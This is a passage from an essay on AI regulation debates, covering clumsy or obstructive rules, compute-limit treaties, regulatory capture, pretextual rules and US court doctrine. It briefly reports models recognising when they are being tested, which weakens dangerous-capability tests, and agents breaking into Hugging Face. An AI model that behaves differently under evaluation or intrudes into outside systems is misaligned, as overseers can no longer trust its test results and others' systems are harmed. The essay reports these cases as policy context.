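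Salib's critics also feared a patchwork of incompatible state laws. He answered that a first law cannot conflict with laws that don't exist, and that later states might copy it, which they largely did. But someone who accepts whatever law is on offer may end up with less than they agreed to. The New York law Salib had defended became weaker before it was final. The version he described carried penalties of $10 million to $30 million, while Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* gives a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

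Salib says he is generally sceptical of AI regulation, and he praised the RAISE Act for being gentle. It applied only to companies that spent over $100 million on training, let them choose their own safeguards, barred private lawsuits and capped the fines. Lowenstein would have removed each of these limits. Salib accepts vague wording to get protection against disasters, whereas Lowenstein would want it even in a bill that protected nobody.

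Michael Dickens wants a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe. Dickens (2026), in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, asked what lesser rules would achieve in the meantime, and judged them one by one:

- **Export controls on advanced chips:** almost a free win, since only chip makers have both the power and the wish to oppose them. They slow AI development abroad and reduce competitive pressure.
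- **A public body that sets safety standards:** useful mainly because it would settle who oversees the companies if later laws demand oversight.
- **Tests for dangerous capabilities:** overrated, but still one of the better options. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and a test does not make a model safe.
- **Security against theft of models:** very valuable if it worked, but rules strict enough to work would hardly count as weak. Even the best available security cannot keep out the most skilled thieves.
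- **Protection for whistleblowers:** another free win, though a small one.
- **Published safety frameworks:** a minor win. Most leading companies already publish one, and he expects them to drop it when it becomes inconvenient. A duty to follow the framework might lead them to promise less.
- **Incident reports:** too dependent on luck, because a frightening incident may not happen, or may come too late.
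- **Advance notice of large training runs:** harmless, but he can't see what it would accomplish without further rules.

The state laws rely mostly on frameworks and incident reports, and Dickens expects little from them. He still welcomes the laws, partly because they might make politicians more willing to pass stronger ones. He looked for evidence of this effect and found it inconclusive. A 1983 review covered psychological experiments on whether people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. The results were mixed and sometimes showed the opposite. Passing weak laws might instead lead politicians to decide that they had already dealt with AI.

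He does not count delay in favour of weak rules, except where export controls slow foreign developers. He lists slower technological progress among the drawbacks of weak rules because people would get the benefits of AI later, though he thinks the reduction in extinction risk easily justifies the delay. He would rather campaign for strong rules, but publicly supporting SB 53 or the RAISE Act has little downside when no stronger bill is competing with them.

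### Why people who distrust regulators may prefer a ban

John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, argues that governments should not regulate AI until they have seen what it does and what harm it causes, as chandsooran explains in *Cochrane's Law*. One reader of a summary of Cochrane's essay agreed that government regulation of AI would probably go badly, and for that reason favoured an international pause. The reader wrote that a pause has "less need for government competence on detailed technical matters".

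An agency that licenses AI models has to judge whether each one is safe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that nobody can yet do this. They work at MIRI, where Yudkowsky's pessimism about alignment is the common view, and they write that nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, "including regulators". Officials who enforce a ban have the easier task of checking whether anyone has trained a model above the permitted size.

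Under their proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations and required approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold for California's disclosure duties and about a quarter of the computation used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Scher and colleagues set it this low because nobody knows at what size a model becomes dangerous. Unlike Lowenstein, they want to leave harmless work alone, so people could keep using existing models and companies could keep developing narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

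A limit on the size of training runs would not work for long by itself. Better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, in five years a run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model as capable as one that now takes 243 (3⁵) times as many, which is more than the 10²⁶ operations specified in the state laws. Scher and colleagues would therefore also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence, though they admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea".

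A ban would be complicated to enforce. Intelligence agencies and police would have to locate the world's AI chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips. They would also interview researchers and check that the smaller training runs used only approved methods. Officials would have to decide which research counts as dangerous and revise the limits when circumstances changed.

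A ban needs a different kind of competence from well-made rules, and probably no less of it. Governments already count dangerous materials, inspect sites and control exports to limit nuclear weapons, but no one has practice in certifying that a superintelligence will behave safely. For someone who thinks officials are slow but capable of counting and inspecting, a ban is the better choice. However, it only postpones the hardest judgement. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have years of proven success and agree on which methods work. Some official body would have to decide whether they had met that standard, and a careless or captured one could get it wrong.

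The case for a treaty also has a gap. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, argues at length that superintelligence would kill everyone. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) notes that the book gives much less argument that a treaty is the best way to prevent this, or that governments must adopt one now. The book's supporters answer part of this in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, saying that any country that understood the threat would want to sign the treaty and help enforce it. A treaty therefore depends largely on convincing leaders, and Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not yet exist. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the prohibitions later.

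### What would make them accept clumsy rules

Alexander weighs how much a rule reduces danger against how much it costs. He thinks adding 1 per cent to training costs would probably be worthwhile if it halved the chance of a catastrophe in the near future. By the same reasoning, he could accept a clumsier and costlier rule if it cut the risk enough and its burden fell on the companies training the largest models. A rule that mostly burdened hospitals would fail his test however much it slowed them. Krishnan's main objection is that rules are hard to remove, so an expiry date might partly win him over, but it would also put off anyone who wanted the delay to last.

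Salib would support a clumsy bill only if it addressed mass-casualty disasters and nobody was offering a better one. Many bad state laws would make him less willing, because he thinks Congress should then be ready to override the states. Dickens already accepts weak rules, and would have reason to oppose one only if it displaced a stronger bill or persuaded politicians that they had done enough.

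Advocates of a halt to AI development have to consider how complete it would be. Holden Karnofsky, who was then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and is married to the president of Anthropic, discussed this in *We're Not Ready* (2023). He wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause work on more capable AI, but he feared that campaigners might get a partial pause full of loopholes, which could leave development to the people who worried least. He considered two imperfect versions. In the first, Congress would, with broad public support, forbid training runs larger than the biggest so far until scientists could show that the risks were limited. He thought this would probably be good even with weak enforcement, no foreign participation and no limits on chips or algorithms, because it would show other countries how seriously America took the danger. In the second, a president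 would impose the pause by executive order, enforcement would be patchy, and the next administration would probably cancel it. He thought this would be bad, but he had little confidence in either judgement.

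## The case that badly made rules would make AI more dangerous

Karnofsky feared that a pause full of loopholes would leave AI development to the people least worried about its dangers. Other critics have a similar objection to clumsy regulation in general. They think even someone who only wants delay should care about the quality of a rule, because a bad one may slow safety research more than it slows the AI companies.

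Suppose the companies would build AGI in 10 years at their present speed, and researchers would need 12 years to learn how to align it. A rule that cuts the companies' speed by a fifth moves AGI to 12.5 years from now, and the researchers finish in time. If the same rule also cuts the researchers' speed by a tenth, they need 13.3 years and finish ten months too late. The rule then achieves nothing, but it does no harm either, since without it the researchers would have been two years late. It does harm only if the researchers were going to succeed. If they needed 9 years, and the rule cut their speed by 30 per cent and the companies' by a fifth, they would finish about four months late instead of a year early. The objection is therefore strongest for people who think humanity has a fair chance, and its supporters have to show that the rules would slow safety research more than the companies.

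Any delay can do harm if unused chips pile up, rivals catch up or the pause never ends. These critics make a narrower complaint about how a bad rule affects the people and companies who work under it.

### Paperwork for the safety team

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* (2023), by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer 1a3orn, describes four ways regulation could make AI more dangerous, each in a very short story. Some of the stories are incompatible, but 1a3orn strongly expected more than one of the patterns to appear if heavy regulation passed.

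In the first story, Alice works on an AI company's safety team, and a government agency must approve each model before launch. Her new model is slightly worse than the last one at recognising people with facial tattoos, heavy piercings or partly shaved heads, which breaks the law's equity clauses. Alice thinks this hardly matters. She is much more worried about abilities of the model that nobody has fully explored, but she has spent two months on them and found nothing dangerous. Congress passed the rules before the company's latest technique existed, so they don't cover what worries her. Her manager threatens to fire her unless she works only on the approval.

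1a3orn expected real cases to be far more common than the story suggests and only slightly harder to spot. Almost every AI safety theorist has a different theory of it, so legislators are unlikely to pick the right one.

Lowenstein would want this paperwork, because he counted the time DeepMind spends on forms about jobs as time it does not spend "blowing up the world". One of his supporters added that even rules about trivial issues would probably support safety teams. The two sides assume different people will fill out the forms. If engineers do it, the company builds its next model more slowly, but if Alice does it, the company loses the person who was looking for danger. Techdirt's *We're Going Down A Very Dangerous Path With AI Regulation* (2023) expected mandatory risk assessments to become "useless busy work" for lawyers, which would not slow engineers or safety staff by much. A company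 that wants its next model soon will give the forms to whoever is least needed to build it, which favours 1a3orn's guess over Lowenstein's.

Nobody seems to have measured how much time safety staff now spend on compliance, but there is better evidence that rules can miss the real hazard. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI reported the incident to the European Union's AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the European duty to report such incidents nevertheless has important limits, and that similar incidents will go unreported unless regulators interpret it in light of its purpose. It also mentions assessments that American state laws may be ill-equipped for such events. The drafters of these laws had serious AI incidents in mind, so a bill full of clauses about jobs and gender identity would be even more likely to miss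 them.

Someone who wants to obstruct AI could avoid Alice's problem by restricting chips or construction permits, which involve no safety staff. But the story is a strong objection to the bill Lowenstein proposed, because every trivial clause he added to win votes would give Alice another task.

### Permission for familiar applicants

In 1a3orn's second story, a small group wants computing time for an interpretability experiment that poses no risk. The agency that rations compute refuses without giving a reason, but it approves very large requests from the leading AI companies and from the defence contractors Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Officials regard those firms as national assets and have dealt with them for years, and the rules were drafted around the kind of request they make. One of the researchers protests that the government created the agency to reduce the risk of extinction.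 Her colleague thinks that a coalition with contradictory aims created it, so it has procedures instead of a goal, and their group does not fit the procedures.

1a3orn says regulation can favour the "legible-to-the-state", meaning organisations that officials already recognise and know how to process. The example given is NEPA, the American law on environmental impact statements, which has exemptions that speed up oil and gas projects but few for similar renewable ones. Tabarrok, who also cites NEPA, thinks AI safety campaigners could at best hope to match the environmental movement of the 1970s, which won some of the most powerful regulations ever passed. Those laws now obstruct the replacement of fossil fuels. Highways have exemptions that high-speed rail lacks, and he says the paperwork hurts Terraform Industries, a small company trying to make fuel with solar power, much more than it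 hurts Shell.

One of Tabarrok's readers replied that a single bad law proves little. The reader said Tabarrok would have to show that failures like NEPA are more relevant or more common than successes such as the Clean Air Act or the bans on leaded petrol and ozone-damaging chemicals. That is a good defence of regulation, but it doesn't support the obstruction position, because the successful rules were aimed at particular harms.

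Lowenstein had conceded that regulation posed a risk to MIRI. Even if the law exempted alignment research, he wrote, courts might read the exemption so narrowly that the agency would regulate the institute as soon as it switched on a computer. He called this "an alignment problem for regulation". A supporter found it hard to imagine, because regulators usually step in where a product could harm consumers, and MIRI sells nothing. But an agency that regulates only products would also leave DeepMind's most dangerous in-house work unregulated.

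Other critics expected legal costs to drive some small safety teams out of the field. A reader of *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment* noted that the more responsible companies are the most likely to comply, so they would lose the most time. The same reader thought that alignment research probably becomes more productive as AGI gets close, so a rule that binds the leading companies would take away some of their most useful months.

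None of this has happened in the United States so far. The state laws do not ration compute, and safety institutes and university laboratories fall far below the revenue threshold for the laws' most extensive duties. The treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed would come closer, because officials would have to approve many training runs, including those of safety researchers.

A size threshold or a firm exemption would deal with most of the problem, but someone has to draft it precisely and keep the courts from narrowing it. Lowenstein's claim that supporters of obstruction need not care about drafting is therefore wrong for any law under which people must ask for compute, and those are the laws most likely to slow frontier AI.

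### Safety methods that go out of date

A proposed American law, the Responsible AI Act, would have made developers of advanced AI apply for a licence and follow safety standards. One critic predicted that officials would produce rules at least six months out of date during a national emergency, and years or decades out of date at any other time. The critic thought that if the approved safety methods were as old as the approved medical ones, the law would greatly increase the danger by the time AI became powerful enough to transform the world.

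The critic gave the example of regulators prohibiting agents built on language models, which learn mostly from human text and which some researchers think are among the safest kinds to build. If developers later produced agents that learned mainly by trial and error, people would face them without thousands of harmless assistants that could have helped to secure computers and watch for hostile behaviour. Regulation can also discourage safety work, because a large project can bear only so much risk, and a developer who is already unsure of getting a licence will be less willing to try an unfamiliar safety technique.

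A defender of the proposal accepted that this could happen but doubted the example, because the same law would probably restrict the trial-and-error agents too. Another defender could not think of any safety technique that officials might plausibly ban. The first defender also argued that giving regulators a button to stop training would clearly be good. The critic agreed that a button would avoid these problems if officials rarely pressed it, but asked whether officials, Congress, or anyone who could file a lawsuit would control it.

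Outdated standards are dangerous when a new system passes a test designed for an old one and the agency approves it. Someone who wants delay might still welcome them, because a company that cannot show its new system meets the test has to wait. Companies would also try to avoid the test. *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* predicts that they will present a more capable model as a slight improvement on an approved one, and compares this with Boeing, which certified its 737 MAX as a version of an older aircraft. Two of the new planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A company that avoided the test this way would also avoid the delay. One reader objected that regulation has still made flying extremely safe overall, which is true, although aviation regulators have had decades of accidents to learn from.

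The American state laws avoid the problem of outdated standards by letting each developer choose and publish its own methods. Experience with tests for dangerous capabilities suggests that a fixed standard could become outdated quickly. Many people once hoped these tests would reveal which models were unsafe, but, as Dickens observed, models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A law that treated passing the tests as proof of safety would now be approving some models that don't deserve it.

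This objection applies to laws that grant permission when a company meets a standard, but not to a law that forbids training above a certain size, however crude the limit. A supporter of obstruction could therefore accept the argument and ask for a ban of this kind instead.

### Civilian rules and military AI

Tabarrok grants that government control would probably slow AI overall, but thinks it would make AI more dangerous. Politicians need to satisfy their own country's voters at the next election, whereas most of the harm from human extinction would fall on other countries and later generations. Politicians also gain from having better weapons than their rivals. He therefore expects governments to restrict commercial AI while developing it for drones, policing and propaganda, so the worst uses would advance relative to the rest.

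He cites the precedent of nuclear technology, which governments regulated strictly while racing one another to build the most dangerous weapons in history. They also cracked down on civilian use, and he calls the nuclear power industry "worse than stagnant".

David Mathers replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that governments can restrict OpenAI very little and still spend heavily on military AI, so the fear of military AI is no reason to leave OpenAI alone. He added that commercial companies do much of the basic science, so any rule that slows them will also slow military AI, even if legislators passed it only to protect the jobs of cartoon voice actors.

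Mathers's second point is probably the best defence of clumsy rules against Tabarrok, because it holds even if legislators don't have good intentions. But it depends on armed forces continuing to rely on commercial models. If a government responded to a slow commercial sector by hiring its researchers, the rule would have moved the work somewhere the public could see less of it.

The EU's AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, already exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. This shows that legislators do exempt the military, but not that military AI has sped up as a result.

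People who fear AI also disagree about how much government adds to the danger. The AI researcher Richard Ngo said in a reply to Tabarrok that regulation strict enough to satisfy the most pessimistic campaigners had a significant chance of causing disaster, either through totalitarian rule or because governments would be worse at alignment than companies. He thought that people who put the chance of doom at 10 per cent might no longer be natural allies of those who put it above 80.

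Under the formula for Lowenstein's agency, for someone who thinks the chance of survival is already 95 per cent, an agency with a 5 per cent chance of stopping AGI raises that chance by only a quarter of a percentage point. The gain would disappear if the agency had even one chance in 380 of turning a good outcome into a disaster.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, answered that campaigners want a pause that applies to the biggest companies, and that some kinds of regulation would make totalitarian rule less likely. A rule could meet Tabarrok's objection by limiting chips for everyone, including armed forces. Few governments would agree to that, and legislators seeking defence contractors' votes would be the least likely to propose it.

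### Capture by the largest companies

In 1a3orn's last story, two unemployed men discuss the effects of a 2025 law that banned training models with more than a set amount of computing unless the developer had a licence. The law ended useful open models, which anyone could download, study and adapt. Everyone had to buy AI from the largest companies, whose profits doubled. Soon three of them were making more than half of everything manufactured in the United States. The men complain that the government rewarded these companies with a monopoly for promising to make AI safe.

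In this argument, regulatory capture speeds up AI as well as being unfair. Frontier companies need money to train larger models, and they make more of it when a law removes their small competitors. Such a law also takes open models away from outside researchers who examine how they work. Howard (2023) likewise argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that strict licensing and surveillance of models would probably backfire by concentrating power.

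In 2023, large companies seemed to see an advantage in the EU's AI rules. Techdirt pointed out that OpenAI and Meta had said they supported the EU's approach, and that *Time* had found passages written by OpenAI's lobbyists in the draft law. But many European companies warned that the rules would leave them unable to keep up.

The American laws of 2025 and 2026 have worked differently. Their revenue threshold puts the fullest duties on the largest developers, which gives smaller rivals a slight advantage, and companies have continued to release open models. New York's fines did shrink before its law was final, which shows that a rule can be weakened as it passes through a legislature, but doesn't show who was responsible.

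One of Lowenstein's supporters had welcomed regulatory capture because a few companies can agree to slow down more easily than many can. One of 1a3orn's unemployed men mocks this idea by saying that "coordination is always easier if only a few people have power". In another argument over regulation, someone objected that leaving advanced AI to a few companies would certainly produce a familiar kind of dystopia, and that a speculative risk of extinction could not justify it. People who think extinction is likely will reject that conclusion, but they still need the remaining companies to slow down, and a company with larger profits might spend them on reaching AGI first.

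Regulatory capture also undermines the comparison with the FDA. A reader of *The Regulatory Option* argued that the FDA impedes progress so well because it protects established drug companies from newcomers. An AI agency that worked the same way would hold up newcomers while giving the established companies, which are the closest to AGI, official cover for work that was not obviously dangerous.

Kokotajlo told Ngo that he had come to think regulatory capture was the most likely outcome, and that this made him seriously question whether campaigning for regulation was helping. He saw a high risk that rules based on testing and safeguards would produce a pause that spared the big companies. He liked the idea of a simple pause because it is harder to capture than a more nuanced policy, but he thought the companies were too powerful for one to happen. At a minimum, he wanted the companies to tell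 the public what their internal systems could do, so that nobody could run a secret AGI project.

His reasoning separates crudeness from vagueness, which Lowenstein treated as one property. A crude rule, such as a fixed limit on computing, leaves officials little room to favour anyone, while a vague rule with arbitrary powers leaves them a lot, and the companies with the best lawyers will take advantage of it. Lowenstein asked for vagueness and arbitrary powers because he expected them to stop everyone, but if companies are likely to capture the regulators, he should have asked for crude rules instead.

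### Campaigns that speed AI up

Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies industrial economics, thinks the damage may start before any law passes. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), he argues that people who spent two decades warning about AI persuaded others to build it. By his account, DeepMind's first investor was Peter Thiel, a donor to Yudkowsky's institute who had met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. Yudkowsky's arguments inspired the team that founded OpenAI, and Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety a few months before they helped start the company. Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Four years later, some of OpenAI's staff left to found Anthropic, citing concerns about alignment.

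Landau-Taylor expects lobbying to lead to the same mistake. He thinks that if campaigners convince the American government that AI is the key to the future and too dangerous for private companies, the government will develop it for the military, as it did with earlier powerful technologies. The same researchers would do the work in military laboratories, "mouthing platitudes about 'safety'".

His history is good evidence that warnings about AI attracted founders and money. It is harder to tell how much they sped up AI's progress, because Google and others had their own reasons to invest in it. His prediction has not been properly tested. By October 2026 no federal law required companies to get a licence to build the leading models, and private companies still built them, so neither the burdensome regulation he opposed nor the military takeover he predicted had happened.

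His warning applies less to Lowenstein's plan than to open campaigning. People who ask for a halt because superintelligence could outfight any army are also telling legislators that AI could give their country overwhelming power. A lobbyist can avoid sending that message by talking about jobs and discrimination instead. This pretext makes the obstruction position look dishonest, but it also makes it less likely to start an arms race.

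Welcoming clumsy regulation also risks letting allies take over the cause. Landau-Taylor describes how groups worried about misinformation and bias adopted the term "AI safety", until the people who had coined it gave it up. Tabarrok recalls Sam Altman's appearance before the Senate in May 2023, where Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Tabarrok concludes that fear of AI lends support to all sorts of policies, many of them nonsensical. Lowenstein would welcome such policies if they reached frontier AI, but a senator whose main concern is jobs has no reason to make sure that they do.

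Another reader of Tabarrok's essay drew the opposite lesson about tactics. The reader argued that interest groups will shape AI law whether or not safety campaigners take part, so campaigners do best to act as one more interest group and make a narrow request of their own. As an example, the reader cited Germany's investment in solar research in the early 2000s, which greatly helped the climate. Its supporters did not also have to back Germany's restrictions on nuclear power.

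## Whether seeking delay for its own sake abandons good governance

A campaigner who asks for a committee on AI bias in order to stall AI cannot tell legislators the truth, as someone could who made a narrow request and really wanted it, as that reader advised. Some critics would therefore object to the obstruction position even if the delay worked and safety researchers lost no time to paperwork. They think that people who support a rule because it will work badly have given up on governing well.

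This charge has four parts:

- Honesty: supporters defend a rule by its effect on jobs or bias when they want it for the delay.
- Legality: an agency that adopts a rule for a reason it hides may be breaking the law.
- Accountability: if a rule has no stated standard, companies cannot meet it, auditors cannot judge it and nobody knows when to lift it.
- Consistency: many people who would welcome a slow AI agency condemn drug and building regulators for being slow.

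No single critic makes the whole charge. James Pethokoukis, an economics writer who favours faster growth, accuses opponents of AI of hiding their motives, and the economist Tyler Cowen asks how anyone would know when to end a delay. A member of LessWrong wrote a post to answer people who seemed puzzled by the inconsistency. The legal part seems to have no prominent advocate, but it follows from how American courts review agencies.

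Two well-known opponents of pausing AI object on other grounds. Thierer (2023), in *On Pausing AI*, reported with approval the view of the AI scientists Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun that governments should address risks from particular applications and leave the underlying technology alone. *Stop the AI Pause*, by Orrell, Thierer and Meserole, recommended using existing legal tools "instead of freezing AI". These objections concern what a pause would cover, and they would apply equally to an honest one. Dean Ball opposes pauses because he does not believe in the danger that would justify them, which helps supporters of a pause.

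### Reasons that are not the real ones

Pethokoukis (2026), in *AI frontier models as America's new frontier*, says ordinary Americans dislike a new data centre because it uses too much power, land or water. He says professional activists care little about the water and treat data centres as a "convenient vector" for attacking AI itself.

In the 2023 LessWrong essay *Assume Bad Faith*, Zack M. Davis uses a parable to explain what is wrong with such arguments. A factory owner wants to expand onto neighboring wetlands, and the head of a local environmental group wants to stop him. The commission that can block the expansion has a mandate to protect birds but not wetlands. The environmentalist therefore tells the commission that, according to the latest science, Examplene, a gas the factory emits in small amounts, makes birds sad. The owner replies that, according to even newer science, it makes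 them happy. Their real dispute is over the expansion, not the birds.

Davis calls this a conflict disguised as a disagreement. Whoever wins the wetlands, everyone else ends up knowing less about Examplene, because both sides have been promoting whatever evidence suits them. He suggests that people either argue about the evidence and leave motives out of it, or state their motives openly and bargain over what each side wants. He recommends sticking to the evidence most of the time, because few people can discuss each other's motives well.

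A pretext also stops working once the stated problem is fixed. If the owner fits a filter that catches the gas, the environmentalist has no argument left and the wetlands are lost. A committee on AI bias would have to clear a model once it treated everyone alike, however dangerous it was in other ways. Lowenstein's solution was to add duties until no company could finish complying, but that leaves companies with no standard to meet.

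In August 2023 the Center for AI Policy, a new group lobbying for AI regulation, introduced itself on LessWrong. Sceptics replied that it would create a powerful, opaque bureaucracy that understood little and would fall under the industry's control. One member responded by quoting Davis's parable. This member thought the sceptics were right about those dangers but doubted that the dangers were their main reason for objecting, since most of them did not think AI was likely to kill everyone. The group's supporters had the opposite incentive, to play the dangers down. The underlying disagreement was about whether the threat was serious enough to justify a powerful regulator. Another member answered that the group's job was to make good policy, and that a bad policy was a problem no matter who pointed it out. That is the better response, and it is close to Davis's own advice.

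A third participant described what this kind of suspicion does to a movement, complaining that organisations worried about AI chose terms such as "AI proliferation" for their ugly sound, wrote introductions for beginners that sold a story, and mentioned the side effects of their policies almost solely to minimise them. The participant wanted to read these organisations' proposals without automatically expecting them to hide something. This is only one bitter comment, and someone else disputed its examples. But the writer had belonged to the same community for years, and was angry at people who had proposed nothing as devious as Lowenstein's bill.

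AI companies face a similar temptation. One LessWrong reader pointed out that a company can call for regulation in general to sound more credible when it opposes each particular bill.

Defenders of the obstruction position can reply that they make their case in public. Lowenstein posted *The Regulatory Option* publicly on LessWrong, called politicians' concern about jobs and bias "a gift", and asked readers to tell him what he had overlooked. Davis's essay helps show the limits of this reply by contrasting a soldier who waves a flag of surrender and then fires with a soldier in uniform who simply fires. Both mean to kill, but only the first acts in bad faith. Lowenstein's post was open about its aim, like the soldier in uniform, but he would be acting in bad faith if he told a senator that he shared her concern about discrimination.

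Supporters of delay can also reply that laws often serve several motives. The economist Bruce Yandle gave the standard example in 1983. Baptists supported laws that closed bars on Sundays because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers supported the same laws because they sold more liquor when the bars closed. The laws could pass without either group lying about its reasons. Someone who fears extinction from AI can likewise tell a trade union openly that they want the same bill for different reasons.

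This second reply covers people who accept a clumsy bill or merely tolerate other groups' obstruction, but it applies poorly to someone who designs a bill to be dysfunctional. A senator who asks for a clause on discrimination wants it to work, while the lobbyist who drafts it for her hopes it won't. If the lobbyist succeeds, the senator doesn't get what she asked for, whereas the Baptists did get their Sunday closing.

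### What an American court does with a contrived reason

In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs how agencies make rules. Anyone harmed by a rule can usually sue, and a court will set the rule aside if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In practice the agency must explain its decision, and the court judges that explanation instead of inventing a better one. If the explanation is false, the court has nothing useful to judge.

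The Supreme Court dealt with this in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, had announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. But documents that came out in the lawsuit showed that Ross had wanted the question since soon after taking office. His staff had looked for another agency to request it, and had tried two offices that do not enforce the Voting Rights Act before getting the request from the Justice Department.

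Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the Court, found that Ross had the power to ask the question and that the evidence before him could support asking it. But the justices held, by five votes to four, that the only reason he gave "seems to have been contrived", and they sent the decision back to his department. The government dropped the question within weeks.

Roberts limited the ruling. Officials may still arrive in office with a policy in mind, look for reasons to support it, and have unstated reasons alongside the stated one. Courts do not normally inquire into officials' private motives without strong evidence of bad faith, and the evidence against Ross was unusually good. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's decision solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate explanation.

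Suppose an AI agency required every company to study employment effects before releasing a model. If internal messages showed that officials thought the studies worthless and wanted only to hold back frontier models, a judge could call the explanation contrived and return the rule to the agency. If the officials cared about jobs and also welcomed the delay, the rule would probably stand. The reply about mixed motives therefore has some legal support, but it doesn't cover an agency whose only stated reason is a sham. If an agency simply left applications undecided, courts could order a decision under another part of the 1946 Act, which covers decisions "unreasonably delayed", though judges use that power sparingly.

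The ruling hardly affects Congress. Since *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court has generally refused to strike down an otherwise valid statute because legislators had a hidden motive, though it looks harder at motive in some cases, such as when they may have intended racial discrimination. Lowenstein wanted to put his clauses on jobs and gender identity into the statute itself, so courts would probably uphold them despite the pretext. His vague wording would be more vulnerable, because courts can refuse to enforce penalties under a law too unclear for companies to know what it forbids. And since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The loose language that Lowenstein expected to empower cautious officials therefore now gives more of the power to judges, some of whom would read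 it in the companies' favour.

Sometimes a law is more likely to survive in court if its supporters choose a convenient reason for it. In 1976 California barred new nuclear power stations until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste. Because federal law reserved radiation safety to federal regulators, a ban on safety grounds would have been invalid. The Supreme Court upheld the ban in 1983 because the state said its concern was cost, and the justices declined to look into its true motive. If Congress took over AI safety in the same way, state legislators who feared a catastrophe would have a legal reason to justify restrictions on other grounds, such as electricity prices.

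### Delay without a standard

Cowen (2023), in *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves*, asked what proof would be enough to let AI progress resume. He was writing about a voluntary pause, and he feared that politicians would polarise the question and extend the delay indefinitely. Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, raised the same doubt in Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026), saying, "A pause is fine — but then what?" Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* accepts many of the concerns about unchecked AI but argues that a pause cannot substitute for "actual AI governance".

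These critics had open proposals for a pause in mind. Their question is even harder to answer for someone who wants a rule because it is vague. If a statute requires companies to prevent "harm to public welfare" without defining the phrase, a company can't know when it has complied. An inspector can't show that the rule has failed, because it set no specific goal.

Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, offer some tests for a good rule that make the problem clearer. Both are law scholars who think legislators are more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting. If a legislature must regulate AI, they want it to use three devices:

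- A sunset clause, under which the rule expires unless its supporters can show that it deserves renewal.
- A sunrise clause, which keeps the rule from taking effect until the agency has the staff, the measurements and the independent testers to enforce it.
- A retrospective review, in which someone named in advance checks whether the rule reduced the harm it addressed and what else it did.

Two American examples show how regulation can go ahead without a good understanding of its costs and benefits. California's fire-safety rule for furniture became a national standard in practice, and manufacturers filled sofas with flame retardants whose health costs people understood only later. Federal agencies have written environmental impact statements for half a century, at perhaps $250,000 to $2 million each. Yet the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress,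 found little information on the costs and benefits of the process.

A rule written to work badly would fail all three tests. Its designer wants the agency to start work before it understands what it is regulating. If the rule's stated purpose is fairness, reviewers will measure fairness. They won't measure how many months the rule added before AGI or what researchers did with those months, which are the only results the designer cares about. So the designer can't learn from the review either, and wouldn't find out if the rule had merely moved work in-house.

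Someone who openly seeks delay can pass the tests much more easily. Congress could forbid training runs above a stated size for three years, appoint a panel to report on progress in alignment, and require a new vote to continue. A supporter might dislike the expiry date, since it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to keep waiting. But that disagreement is about how long to delay, and everyone could see what they were voting on. The federal data-centre bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in 2026 falls somewhere in between. According to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, it would last until Congress passes legislation that "ensures the safety and prosperity of the American people". Almost any legislator could claim that this condition had or had not been met.

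Reviews would sometimes embarrass the people who asked for delay. Supporters of the 2023 call for a pause on models beyond GPT-4 had warned of catastrophe. In a column published by ArcaMax, Koopman and Frazier write that there was no pause, progress sped up and "nothing fundamentally broke". Supporters can fairly reply that surviving several models is little evidence about later, more capable ones, and a rule with a review date would oblige them to make that argument to legislators.

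Dickinson and Frazier set a stricter standard than ordinary politics meets. They concede that the United States probably won't adopt statutes that satisfy it, because voters reward visible action over patient revision. Most existing laws also fall short, so a supporter of obstruction may wonder why AI rules alone should have to be better. The difference is that sponsors of an ordinary flawed law have to defend it when it fails at its purpose, while someone who wanted it to fail has no reason to repair it.

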